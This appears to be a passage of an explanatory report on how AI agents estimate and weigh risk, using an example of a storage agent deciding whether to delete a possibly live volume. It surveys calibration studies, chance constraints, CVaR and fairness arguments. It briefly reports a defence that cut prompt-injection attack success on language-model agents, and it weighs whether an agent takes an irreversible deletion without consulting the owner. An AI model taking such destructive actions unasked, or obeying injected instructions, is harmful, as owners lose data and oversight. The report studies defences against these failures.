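A risk step needs its estimate before the work begins, but asking for forecasts at that point did not solve the problem. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%. Discrimination was weak for all three models, between 0.53 and 0.64. It was slightly better before the work than after, possibly because a plausible solution reassures the reviewer, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

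When the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Correcting GPT's original forecasts with a fitted curve instead reduced its error to 0.01. But GPT's discrimination was only 0.58, so even the corrected forecasts were little help in telling good solutions from bad ones.

More recent models also overestimate their success, to different degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were most overconfident on hard reasoning tests and underconfident on easy ones. A single correction, such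 as subtracting 20 points from every forecast, would therefore make some forecasts worse.

Experience during a task doesn't reliably improve an agent's forecast of whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to forecast their chance of success again after every tool call in a software task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident during the task, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. In another experiment, models could accept or decline paid tasks, and saw the results of the ones they had accepted. Their choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so they accepted too many tasks they would fail. Some models learned to decline more often, although none fully lost its overconfidence.

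Training can improve the forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence that matched its eventual results. The model got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Such an agent could warn that deleting volumes is generally risky for it, but still fail to predict which particular deletion will go wrong.

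Language models make better estimates when they start from relevant data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), researchers gave panels of models the success rates of various agents on cybersecurity tests and asked them to estimate the rate of an agent they had left out. Calibration error was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The estimates were less accurate when the missing agent was better than all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate. The storage agent should therefore tell a model that 10 of 500 volumes were live before asking about this one.

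An agent can fail harmlessly or do damage while succeeding, so predicting whether it will succeed is different from predicting whether it will cause harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of harm more directly in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave seven models records of agents doing digital work and household tasks, and asked whether the next action, or one up to five steps later, would be unsafe.

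Several models had high accuracy but missed many of the unsafe actions. This is possible because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are unsafe, a model that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time. Several models also caught a much smaller share of unsafe actions after the first step, although their accuracy stayed fairly steady. The share of unsafe actions caught is therefore more useful than accuracy for judging a risk step. A later section covers whether such forecasts lead agents to act more safely.

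### Probabilities in the storage example

The storage agent has a usable record, so it estimates probabilities from past frequencies instead of asking a language model to guess. It assigns options A and B the same probability because they share a hazard. For option C, it uses 5%, the rate at which earlier compressions of similar log files caused a fault.

| Option | Harm | Cost if it happens | Probability |
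|---|---|---|---|
| A: Delete the volume | Customers lose live data permanently | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| B: Archive now, delete in a week | Customers lose access until the agent restores the archive | 20 | 0.02 |
| C: Compress log files | A program that reads the logs stops working | 10 | 0.05 |
| D: Ask the owner and wait | No separate harm | 0 | – |

The 0.02 probability for B may be too high, since the owner has a week to notice the plan and object. But the agent has no record of how often owners do that, so it doesn't lower the probability.

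## Turning risk estimates into a choice

The storage agent now has a benefit, a possible cost and a probability for each option, and it needs a rule for choosing between them. The agent gets the benefit whether or not the harm follows, so the cost simply comes off it:

| Option | Result without the harm | Result with the harm | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Delete the volume | 10 | −990 | 2% |
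| B: Archive now, delete in a week | 8 | −12 | 2% |
| C: Compress log files | 5 | −5 | 5% |
| D: Ask the owner and wait | 3 | – | – |

Designers use several rules for this, and they don't all lead to the same option.

### Expected value

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, as in the umbrella example. When an option has only one possible harm, this comes to:

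expected value = benefit − probability × cost

Option A scores 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10. B scores 7.6, C scores 4.5 and D scores 3, so the agent chooses B.

Choosing the option with the highest expected value makes most sense for an agent that faces many similar decisions, because good and bad luck will roughly cancel out over a long series. It makes less sense when one loss can end the series, as when a robot destroys itself. The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing 1,000 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 20, though many people would not consider them equally bad.

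The agent can work out how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the choice. Option A beats B only if the chance of live data is below about 0.2%, or if the harm from losing the data is below 120 instead of the estimated 1,000. The agent's records make a probability that low hard to believe.

### A limit on the probability of harm

A designer can also forbid any option that is too likely to cause a serious loss. Engineers call this a chance constraint:

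P(loss greater than *L*) ≤ *δ*

Suppose the agent may accept no more than a 1% chance of losing more than 100. Option A has a 2% chance of losing 1,000, so the agent rules it out. The other three options can't lose more than 100. The limit doesn't rank them, so the agent needs a second rule. It would pick B whether it ranked them by benefit or by expected value.

This kind of limit is easy to state and to check afterwards. The agent only has to know whether a loss would be above or below 100, so ordered grades of severity can be enough.

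But the limit ignores how far a loss goes beyond 100. According to *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017), chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not losses that vary in size. The paper shows the problem with a closely related measure, value at risk. At the 30% level, this is the lowest cost that an option has at most a 30% chance of exceeding. In the paper's example, one plan costs 1, 2 or 3, and another costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with a 20% chance of the highest cost in each. The value at risk is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot using this measure would choose the plan that might cost 10 billion.

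The storage agent could make the same mistake if it used value at risk at the 5% level, which excludes the 2% chance of disaster and makes option A look like a sure gain of 10.

### Limits for a whole task

An agent that takes many steps needs a risk limit for the whole task, because checking each step separately can be both too strict and too lax. Suppose a robot may take no step with more than a 1% chance of a crash. It would reject a route whose only risk is a single 2% step but accept one with ten steps of 0.9% each, for a total risk of nearly 9%.

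*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) describes a limit on the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget. To stay within this limit, the agent has to consider what has happened so far as well as its current state, because a step that is acceptable at the start of a run may be unacceptable once the agent has used most of the budget.

Several robots can also share a limit on risk. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) describes a planner that gives a team one risk budget and divides it between the robots. If a robot can't find a route within its share, the planner can transfer some from a robot that has more than it needs. Parimi and Williams prefer this to deleting every stretch of a route above a fixed risk threshold, which can rule out a mission whose total risk is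 acceptable. In another version, the planner sets a penalty for risk, and each robot weighs a shorter path against that penalty. With larger budgets, the robots took shorter routes closer to hazards. The planner measures risk by adding up a learned score along each route, so the budget does not directly limit the probability of an accident.

Keeping to a risk limit may reduce performance only slightly. In *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated spacecraft inspects an object in orbit and must avoid a keep-out zone. The planners that took safety into account inspected 97.8% to 99.2% of the coverable surface, compared with 98.5% for a method that simply chose the viewpoints adding the most coverage.

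A guarantee may hold only on average, though. The method in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) guarantees that a robot completes its task with at least a chosen probability, but that probability is averaged over many planning problems. A robot could meet a 95% target overall and still fail much more often in cluttered rooms.

### Weighing the average against the spread

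An agent can also give up some expected value for a more predictable result. One way is to subtract a penalty for how widely the results vary:

score = mean − *R* × standard deviation

The mean is the expected value. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. *R* is the agent's risk aversion, and the next section discusses who should set it.

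The standard deviation is 140 for option A, 2.8 for B, about 2.2 for C and 0 for D. If *R* is 1, B scores 7.6 − 2.8 = 4.8 and D scores 3, so the agent still chooses B. Once *R* rises above about 1.64, B scores less than 3 and the agent asks the owner instead.

Killough and colleagues built this rule into the risk-aware BDI agent mentioned earlier. In their running example, at least one of three robots has to reach a nuclear reactor in time to prevent a meltdown. The robots cross bridges on the way, and narrower bridges are more dangerous.

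### Killough's planner

The agent uses a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones. Such planners normally return only the action with the highest average reward, but Killough and colleagues' version returns every available action with an estimate of its utility and risk.

The immediate risk of an action is the variance of its rewards:

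immediate risk = sum over all outcomes of [probability × (reward − expected reward)²]

In one example, an action gives a reward of 15 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.1. The expected reward is 9.7 and the variance is about 54. Most of that variance comes from the −10, although it is the least likely outcome.

Immediate risk alone would make the agent short-sighted. Killough and colleagues compare joining the army with becoming an accountant. Applying for and accepting either job carries little risk, but the risks afterwards are very different. The planner therefore adds the least risk that the agent would still have to face in each situation the action might lead to:

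total risk = immediate risk + sum over next situations of [probability × lowest total risk of any action available there]

The full formula also includes a discount factor, which can give later risks less weight.

The paper's worked example seems to contain a mistake. An action has an immediate risk of 5.3. It leads with probability 0.7 to a situation where the least risky action has a risk of 10, and with probability 0.3 to one where the only action has a risk of 40. The paper lists these probabilities but leaves them out of the sum, giving a total of 5.3 + 10 + 40 = 55.3. Weighting each later risk by its probability gives 5.3 + 7 + 12 = 24.3.

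The lowest later risk may also be too optimistic, because the agent might not go on to choose the least risky action. Killough and colleagues accept this, since they want to measure the risk that the agent can't avoid. But the planner estimates utility from simulations that favour high-reward actions. An action's utility estimate may therefore be based on crossing a narrow bridge later, while its risk estimate is based on crossing a wide one. The agent would then compare actions by combinations of reward and risk that no single plan offers.

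The planner also has to estimate variance while the search is still running. If it has sampled an action's outcome only once, the estimated variance is zero, so the action could look perfectly safe. The planner therefore samples the outcomes of each new action several times before comparing it with the others.

### Choosing from the planner's list

The agent first drops any action that is worse than another on both utility and risk. Suppose it has three:

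| Action | Utility | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5 | 4,218.75 | 65 |
| Middling | 20 | 9,600 | 98 |
| Bold | 25 | 5,625 | 75 |

The utility and variance figures come from the paper, and this report adds the names. The agent drops the middling action because the bold one has higher utility and lower variance. It then uses the formula for mean and standard deviation to choose between the other two. In the storage example, the same test removes option A because A has a lower mean and a larger spread than B.

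At least one online text of the paper omits the square root from the formula, giving it as utility minus *R* times the variance. The original almost certainly included the root, because Killough and colleagues describe the score as the lower end of an interval around the mean, and an interval in the same units as the mean requires the standard deviation. They also treat an *R* of 1 as low. The agent switches from the bold action to the cautious one at an *R* of about 1.24 with the root but about 0.009 without it, which would make an *R* of 1 extremely cautious.

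*R* can change during a mission. The BDI agent stores plans that raise *R* when the agent learns that another robot has failed, because the mission then depends more on the remaining robots. One set of plans adds 3.5 to *R* after the first failure and 1 after the second. Another adds 2.5 and then 2.

### The bridge experiment

Killough and colleagues tested a single robot 1,000 times at each of several values of *R*. The robot gained 100 for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling, and lost more for longer paths than for short ones.

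As *R* increased, the robot succeeded more often but earned less total reward. Beyond a certain point, its success rate fell too, because it became too cautious to make progress towards the goal. A very high *R* gives predictability almost all the weight in the agent's choice, so the agent may favour an option that predictably fails to reach a reactor.

With three robots, raising *R* after each failure led to more successful missions than keeping *R* fixed at 1, and the robots earned only slightly less reward. This is a good reason to let risk aversion depend on the agent's situation, but the evidence comes from one small simulated world, where the designers wrote the plans themselves and knew which events should raise *R*.

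*A Collaborative Multiagent Framework based on Online Risk-Aware Planning and Decision-Making*, a follow-up by Palomares, Killough and colleagues, sets each robot's risk tolerance from factors such as its remaining battery, the time left and the number of working robots. A planning agent proposes joint actions for the team, and the robots combine their preferences to choose one. Across 100 runs, the team generally completed its mission more often than a team whose planner ignored risk, especially when the bridges were more dangerous.

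The follow-up also replaces the scoring rule. It rescales reward and risk so that the best option on each measure scores 1 and the worst scores 0, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. This makes an option's score depend on which other options are listed. Suppose the storage agent gives reward a weight of 0.2 and safety a weight of 0.8. With all four options listed, it chooses B, because option A's enormous variance pushes B's safety score close to 1. If a designer removes A, which the agent wasn't going to choose anyway, B becomes the riskiest option left, its safety score falls to 0, and the agent switches to D.

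### Variance counts good surprises as risk

Killough and colleagues define risk as the possibility of getting less than the expected utility, but variance also rises when an agent might get more. Majumdar and Pavone show how badly this can go wrong with two plans, each of which has four equally likely costs:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Mean + variance | Mean + standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
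| First plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.62 |
| Second plan | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

The first plan has a lower cost in one case and never a higher one. Because these are costs, the robot adds the penalty and picks the plan with the lowest score, which is the second. Majumdar and Pavone use the variance, but the standard deviation leads to the same choice. Killough and colleagues' test for inferior actions wouldn't prevent this choice, because it compares means and variances instead of results case by case.

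The objection matters less in the bridge example. A robot can't do much better than reaching the goal, so a wide spread of outcomes there mostly means a greater chance of falling. Variance is also easy to compute, because a planner can update it after each simulation without storing earlier results.

A designer can keep the general approach but penalise only results worse than the mean. With this measure, called the semi-deviation, the two plans score 3.29 and 3.39, and the robot correctly chooses the first. The *R* at which the storage agent switches from B to D rises only slightly, from 1.64 to about 1.66, because nearly all of option B's spread comes from the possible harm.

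### What a sound risk measure must satisfy

To work out what to require of a risk measure, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot starts work, its owner has to deposit enough money to cover the damage it might do. The risk measure determines the size of the deposit, and it should meet six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that never costs less than another needs at least as large a deposit. |
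| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of £100 adds £100 to the deposit. |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every possible cost doubles the deposit. |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits. |
| Comonotone additivity | If their costs always rise and fall together, the deposit is exactly that sum. |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same costs and probabilities need the same deposit. |

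Expected cost and worst-case cost both satisfy all six axioms, but Majumdar and Pavone consider neither sufficient. Expected cost makes no extra allowance for a rare disaster, and a car that planned only for the worst case would never drive at all.

Value at risk is not subadditive, meaning that the value at risk of a combination can exceed the sum of its parts' values at risk. Suppose two independent robots each have a 4% chance of causing £100 of damage. At the 5% level, neither needs a deposit. Together they have a 7.8% chance of causing at least one accident, so they need a £100 deposit.

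Mean plus variance fails monotonicity, as the two plans show. Majumdar and Pavone say it meets only law invariance, but it also meets translation invariance, since adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change the variance. Replacing the variance with the standard deviation adds positive homogeneity and subadditivity, but the measure still fails monotonicity, which is the most serious failure for a robot choosing between plans.

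Majumdar and Pavone accept that the two conditions about combining losses may not make sense for low-level control, such as keeping a walking robot upright while it looks at a target. Positive homogeneity is also questionable when a large enough loss would ruin the owner, because doubling the loss could then be more than twice as bad.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, meets all six conditions. It is the average result in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 5%. For a list of possible results, the agent sorts them from worst to best and adds up probabilities until it reaches 5%. It counts only as much of the last result as it needs:

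CVaR = [sum of (probability used × result)] / 0.05

The worst 5% of outcomes for option A consists of the 2% chance of −990 and another 3% in which the result is 10. Their average is (0.02 × −990 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = −390. Option B scores (0.02 × −12 + 0.03 × 8) / 0.05 = 0. Option C scores −5, because its harm has a probability of exactly 5%. Option D scores 3, the highest of the four, so the agent asks the owner.

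Unlike value at risk, CVaR depends on how bad the disaster is. If the possible loss from option A were a million instead of 1,000, option A's score would fall to about −400,000. CVaR also doesn't penalise unexpectedly good outcomes, whereas variance does.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 5%, though. If the agent averages the worst 10% instead, B scores 4 and beats D. Their order switches at 8%. CVaR also depends on the part of the distribution where data are scarcest. If the agent runs 200 simulations, the worst 5% is only 10 of them.

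### Planning with CVaR

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, built CVaR into the same kind of tree search that Killough and colleagues used. Their two planners, CATSO and PATSO, store an approximate distribution of results for each action instead of only the mean. Trinh and colleagues compared them with three ordinary planners in five simulated tasks where the action with the best average differed from the one with the best CVaR. This table shows the average number of disasters in 200 test runs:

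| Task | Ordinary planners | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Path beside a cliff | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze with a guard | 60 to 62 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Betting game | 21 to 23 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Driving | 3 | 3.4 | 0 |

The ordinary planners were designed to maximise average reward, so the results mainly show how much the choice of rule can change an agent's behaviour. In the driving task, CATSO was no safer than the ordinary planners. More detailed distributions used more memory and computing time.

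The treasure hunt shows how this caution can make an agent give up a much higher average reward. The agent can take a certain reward of 2, or go for a treasure with a 40% chance of 500 and a 60% chance of −10. The treasure is worth 194 on average, but CATSO and PATSO took the 2 because they judged each option by the average of its worst 25% of results, which for the treasure are all −10. An agent would have to average more than the worst 61% of results to prefer the treasure. Refusing the gamble is a poor decision if the −10 represents a minor setback. If it represents losing the robot, the penalty should probably have been larger.

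A designer can avoid some of this by using CVaR as a limit instead of a score. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) describes a planner that maximises reward while keeping the CVaR of its costs under a set level. If only costs are counted, the worst 5% of outcomes average 400 for option A, 8 for B and 10 for C. With a limit of 50, the storage agent would reject A and then choose B for its higher expected value, whereas using CVaR as a score led it to choose D.

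### Judging a plan before and after its first step

CVaR can lead an agent to contradict itself over time. Suppose an agent rejects any plan whose worst two-thirds of results average out to a loss. One plan starts with a coin toss. Heads ends the plan with no gain or loss, while tails gives a one-third chance of losing 20 and a two-thirds chance of gaining 20. Before the toss, the worst two-thirds of results average a loss of 5, so the agent rejects the plan. After the toss, it would accept the plan whether the coin landed heads or tails, because the worst two-thirds then average 0.

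After heads, the average is 0, which is acceptable. After tails, the worst two of the three results are a loss of 20 and a gain of 20, so the average is also 0. Before the toss, the agent in effect faces six equally likely results, and the worst four are one loss of 20 and three zeros. Their average loss is 5, so the agent rejects a plan that it would accept whichever way the coin landed.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend calculating risk backwards from the last step. The agent works out the CVaR of each final step, treats those figures as the results of the step before, and continues back to the present. In the example, both sides of the coin have a value of 0, so the whole plan does too. This makes the agent consistent, but the final number is no longer the average of the worst results of the whole task, so it is harder to explain to the person who approves the limit. Trinh and colleagues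 use this method in their planners but judge the finished runs by ordinary CVaR.

### A shared budget for a language-model agent

A system for language-model agents combines this attention to the worst outcomes with a limit on the whole task. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give the agent a fixed risk budget and check each step against what is left of it:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the system samples several possible outputs of that step.
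2. Fixed rules and a language model give each sample a risk cost, based on things such as private data and outside recipients.
3. The system averages the highest costs, with the most weight on the very worst. Majumdar and Pavone's six conditions allow weighted averages of this type.
4. If the average fits within the remaining budget, the agent carries out the step and the system deducts its cost.
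5. If it doesn't fit, the system rejects the action and the agent tries another. After about three failed attempts, the system stops the task and returns a safe fallback response.

Pan and colleagues tested the system against attacks that insert malicious instructions into the agent's prompt. Across four models, the attacks succeeded 77% of the time on average without a defence and 45% with the system. On tasks without an attack, the agents did about as well with the system as without it.

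With an ordinary average in place of the average of the worst costs, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time. Removing the budget raised this to 86%. The first comparison may exaggerate the benefit of looking at the worst costs. An ordinary average is always lower, so keeping the same budget would also have loosened the limit on the agent. A fairer test would have tightened the budget until both versions blocked the same number of harmless steps. The experiments also used deliberate attacks, so they don't show how well the method prevents an agent's own mistakes.

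### Making large losses count for more

A designer can also account for risk by changing how outcomes are scored while keeping the same decision rule. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) uses a utility function to represent an agent's attitude to risk, and the agent then chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. HTN planning builds plans by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. If the function makes losing 20 more than twice as bad as losing 10, the agent avoids large losses without a separate penalty for risk.

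One common choice is exponential utility:

utility = 1 − e^(−*k* × result)

A higher *k* makes the agent more cautious. The storage agent chooses B when *k* is 0.2, C (compressing the log files) when *k* is 0.25, and D when *k* is 0.3. None of the earlier rules leads to C. Option C is more likely than B to cause harm, but its worst result is −5 instead of −12, which is enough at *k* = 0.25 to put it slightly ahead of both B and D.

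Control engineers use a risk measure called entropic risk, which is based on the same function. In Majumdar and Pavone's comparison, it satisfies monotonicity but not positive homogeneity or subadditivity. If the storage agent's scores already reflect how much worse a large loss is than a small one, applying this function would count the difference twice.

### The storage agent's choice

The rules give the following scores. For exponential utility, the score is the guaranteed result that the agent would consider as good as the option.

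| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −10 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 3 | B |
| At most a 1% chance of losing over 100, then expected value | Rejected | 7.6 | 4.5 | 3 | B |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | −150 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 3 | B |
| Mean − 2 standard deviations | −290 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3 | D |
| Average of the worst 10% | −190 | 4 | 0 | 3 | B |
| Average of the worst 5% | −390 | 0 | −5 | 3 | D |
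| Exponential utility, *k* = 0.25 | −974 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3 | C |

Option A fails under all of these rules, so the agent can rule out deleting the volume at once without deciding how cautious to be. It can't choose among the other options as easily.

The choice between B and D also depends on how precisely the agent knows the probability of live data. Based on its records, that probability is between about 1% and 3.6%. Under expected value, B is better than D at any probability up to 25%, which covers the whole range. Under the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, B is better only below 1.25%. That threshold is within the range, so an agent using this rule would need better information about the volume before it could be confident in either choice.

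## Whose tolerance for risk to use, and what expected harm leaves out

An agent that maximises expected value archives the volume (option B), and a sufficiently cautious one asks the owner (option D). The storage agent can't work out from its records how cautious to be, so someone else has to decide. The user is the obvious choice, but the company that built the agent may run thousands of copies of it, and the company has a good reason to want less caution than the user does.

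### One choice or ten thousand

An artificial agent that can't bear moral responsibility acts as a proxy for some human, and it is often unclear which one. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. The human could be the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver, or somebody who controls many agents at once, such as a manufacturer or a regulator.

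In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably prefer the certain rescue. A risk-neutral agent would have to gamble even if the chance of saving three were only 34%.

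Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 independent choices of this kind at once. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so insisting on the certain rescue now looks far too cautious.

The same thing happens with option B. A single choice has a mean of 7.6 and a standard deviation of 2.8. If 10,000 agents make the choice independently, the total has a mean of 76,000 but a standard deviation of only 280, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of choices. Always asking the owner would give a total of 30,000.

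Suppose the user and the designer both score an option by subtracting two standard deviations from its mean. For a single choice, D beats B by 3 to 2, but for all 10,000 choices together, B beats D by 75,440 to 30,000. B is already ahead with two independent choices. So a designer can be just as risk-averse as the user and still want each agent to act as if it were almost risk-neutral.

Thoma sees drawbacks in both answers. If agents copy their users' caution, the overall result will almost certainly be worse, and in the rescue example more people die. If designers impose risk neutrality, companies or governments take over decisions on which reasonable people differ, and users have to accept choices they would not have made. It also becomes harder to say that users and designers share responsibility, because each can object that the choice made sense only from the other's position. In a shorter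 essay on the same argument, Thoma suggests that the right answer may vary with context.

### When large numbers don't help

The designer's argument depends on the errors being independent, but copies of one program often make the same mistake. If all 10,000 agents misjudge their volumes together, the standard deviation is 28,000 instead of 280, and the cautious designer prefers D again. Even a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of agents raises the standard deviation tenfold, to about 2,800. The designer would still clearly prefer B at that level, but one who assumed independence would badly underestimate the chance of a very bad year.

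Some losses are also too large for other choices to make up for. Hansson accepts that maximising expected utility works well for something like seat belts, where a rule that lowers expected deaths from 400 a year to 300 will save about 100 people every year. That approach is less compelling for a single choice between a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people and a 10% chance of killing one. And no series of good decisions could make up for a nuclear war. An agent that could destroy something its owner can't replace faces a smaller version of this problem.

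The number of choices matters more than who makes them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, gives the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100. Each toss is worth $125 on average (the report mistakenly says $250), and 100 tosses have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. The report points out that agents may let people make many more such choices than before, which makes caution about each one less sensible. A user whose storage agent runs every night therefore has some of the designer's reasons for accepting small risks.

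### Fitting an agent to its user

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. A proxy agent represents its user, as a personal assistant does, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, so its developer can set its attitude to risk, much as a pension provider offers a few ready-made portfolios. Developers can also choose a middle option, such as copying the user's attitude within limits or starting from a default that the user can partly adjust.

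A proxy agent has to find out how cautious its user is. Economists often ask people to choose between imaginary lotteries, but Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against using the answers to build agents. People are more cautious with real money than they expect to be. Which of two people appears more cautious also depends on the test, so an agent fitted precisely to one test may be fitted to noise.

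They would rather start by asking the user to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The answer puts the user in one of five groups, each with its own agent. In their travel example, the agent for someone who answers 0 or 1 plans to reach the airport six hours before an international flight. The agent for answers of 4 to 6 allows three hours, and the agent for 9 or 10 allows one. The agent can then adjust to what the user does, but only within one area of life, because the same person may be relaxed about flights and anxious about savings. In one survey they cite, a single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes across such areas.

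The storage agent could use the same method. A designer might have it average the worst 5% of results for very cautious users, which would lead to D, and the worst 10% for typical users, which would lead to B. The designer would still have to choose those percentages, because the user's answer doesn't supply them.

When an agent doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak says it should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without repairing the belts, but not to repair them and arrive late.

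Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's rule treats exposure to a loss as worse than a missed gain, which already assumes considerable risk aversion. They reproduce an investment firm's comparison in which $10,000 grows between 1970 and 2014 to about $390,000 in a cautious portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss was 14% in the cautious portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one. An adviser who chose the cautious portfolio for a client who could have lived with the larger losses would have cost that client a great deal of money. Buchak's rule seems more convincing for seat belts, where the possible loss is a life and caution causes only a short delay.

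### Reckless and negligent developers

Even a perfect proxy can be dangerous if its user is reckless. An agent that copies a driver's horror of being late might decide to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore argue that developers have a duty of care to users and to everyone else the agent affects, which they can breach through recklessness or negligence. A developer is reckless if it knows about a risk and takes too few precautions, like someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes. It is negligent if it doesn't know about the risk but should have found out, like someone who never has the brakes checked.

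To avoid negligence, developers should test how agents with different levels of caution behave and publish the results in terms that users understand. For a travel agent, that could be the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Users who choose with that information take on some of the responsibility. Developers may still have to refuse some settings, such as one that lets a financial agent put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues don't draw a general line between acceptable risk and recklessness, and think it depends on the stakes and the context.

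In option A, this means a developer would be reckless if they knew that 10 of 500 old-looking volumes were live and still let the agent delete them without a backup. A developer who never looked at the records would be negligent.

Handing the decision to a person doesn't always fulfil the duty. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. According to the reporting that Clatterbuck and colleagues rely on, the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash. Investigators named the test driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture, and prosecutors charged only the driver. Option D could fail in a similar way if the storage agent asks the owner one minute before the nightly job and gives no information about the volume, because the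 owner would have little chance to judge the risk before approving.

### Who bears the harm

Hansson objects to adding up expected harms because the total doesn't show who bears them. This objection is more basic than the question of how much risk to accept.

Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so a manager who minimises expected deaths sends him in. Hansson argues that a rational manager may refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

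The sum also ignores who benefits. A polluting factory can be good for a country on balance while the people living near it bear all the health risk and get little of the money. The sum can also miss unfairness in how a victim is chosen. Thoma mentions a case in which one of two people has to suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either. Expected utility scores choosing the victim directly the same as tossing a fair coin, though the coin seems fairer.

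Hansson starts instead from a right not to have others expose us to risk, and asks when something overrides it. Requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would allow some people to exploit others. Requiring that each risk benefit every person exposed to it would stop all car traffic, since a stranger's driving endangers me and does me no good. But people can exchange risks, as when I accept the danger from other people's cars and they accept the danger from mine. Hansson adds that the exchange has to be fair, because a society could otherwise put nearly all the danger on one class of workers who gain only slightly. He proposes that people may impose a risk on someone only within a fair system of shared risks, and only if that person gains from the system.

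This is a standard for judging institutions, and Hansson calls it preliminary. It doesn't give an agent a formula for fairness, but it is a reason to keep a separate estimate for each person or group, because the agent can't recover those estimates from the total.

In 2023, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp described a planner for self-driving cars that estimates the risk to each road user, as probability times harm, for every path the car might take. It then considers the total risk, how evenly the path spreads it, and how the worst-off person fares. In an invented example, one path gives a cyclist a risk of 5 and the passenger a risk of 1, while another gives each of them 3.5. The totals are 6 and 7, so a planner that compares only totals picks the path that is riskier for the cyclist. If it adds the difference between the two people's risks as a penalty, the scores become 10 and 7, and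 it picks the even path. The size of that penalty is a moral choice that someone has to make before the car sets off.

### Looking back from each outcome

Hansson also proposed hypothetical retrospection, a way to choose under uncertainty without reducing everything to one sum. The decision-maker imagines each way an option could turn out and asks whether, looking back, the choice would still be defensible given what was known at the time. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned this into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023).

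The introductory example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. The program tosses the coin because someone who loses the toss can still defend it on the grounds that a good chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. Someone who took the apple would have no such defence for passing up that chance.

For each possible outcome of each option, the program creates an argument that the option was acceptable. An outcome of another option defeats that argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

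1. Did the other outcome do better by some moral principle?
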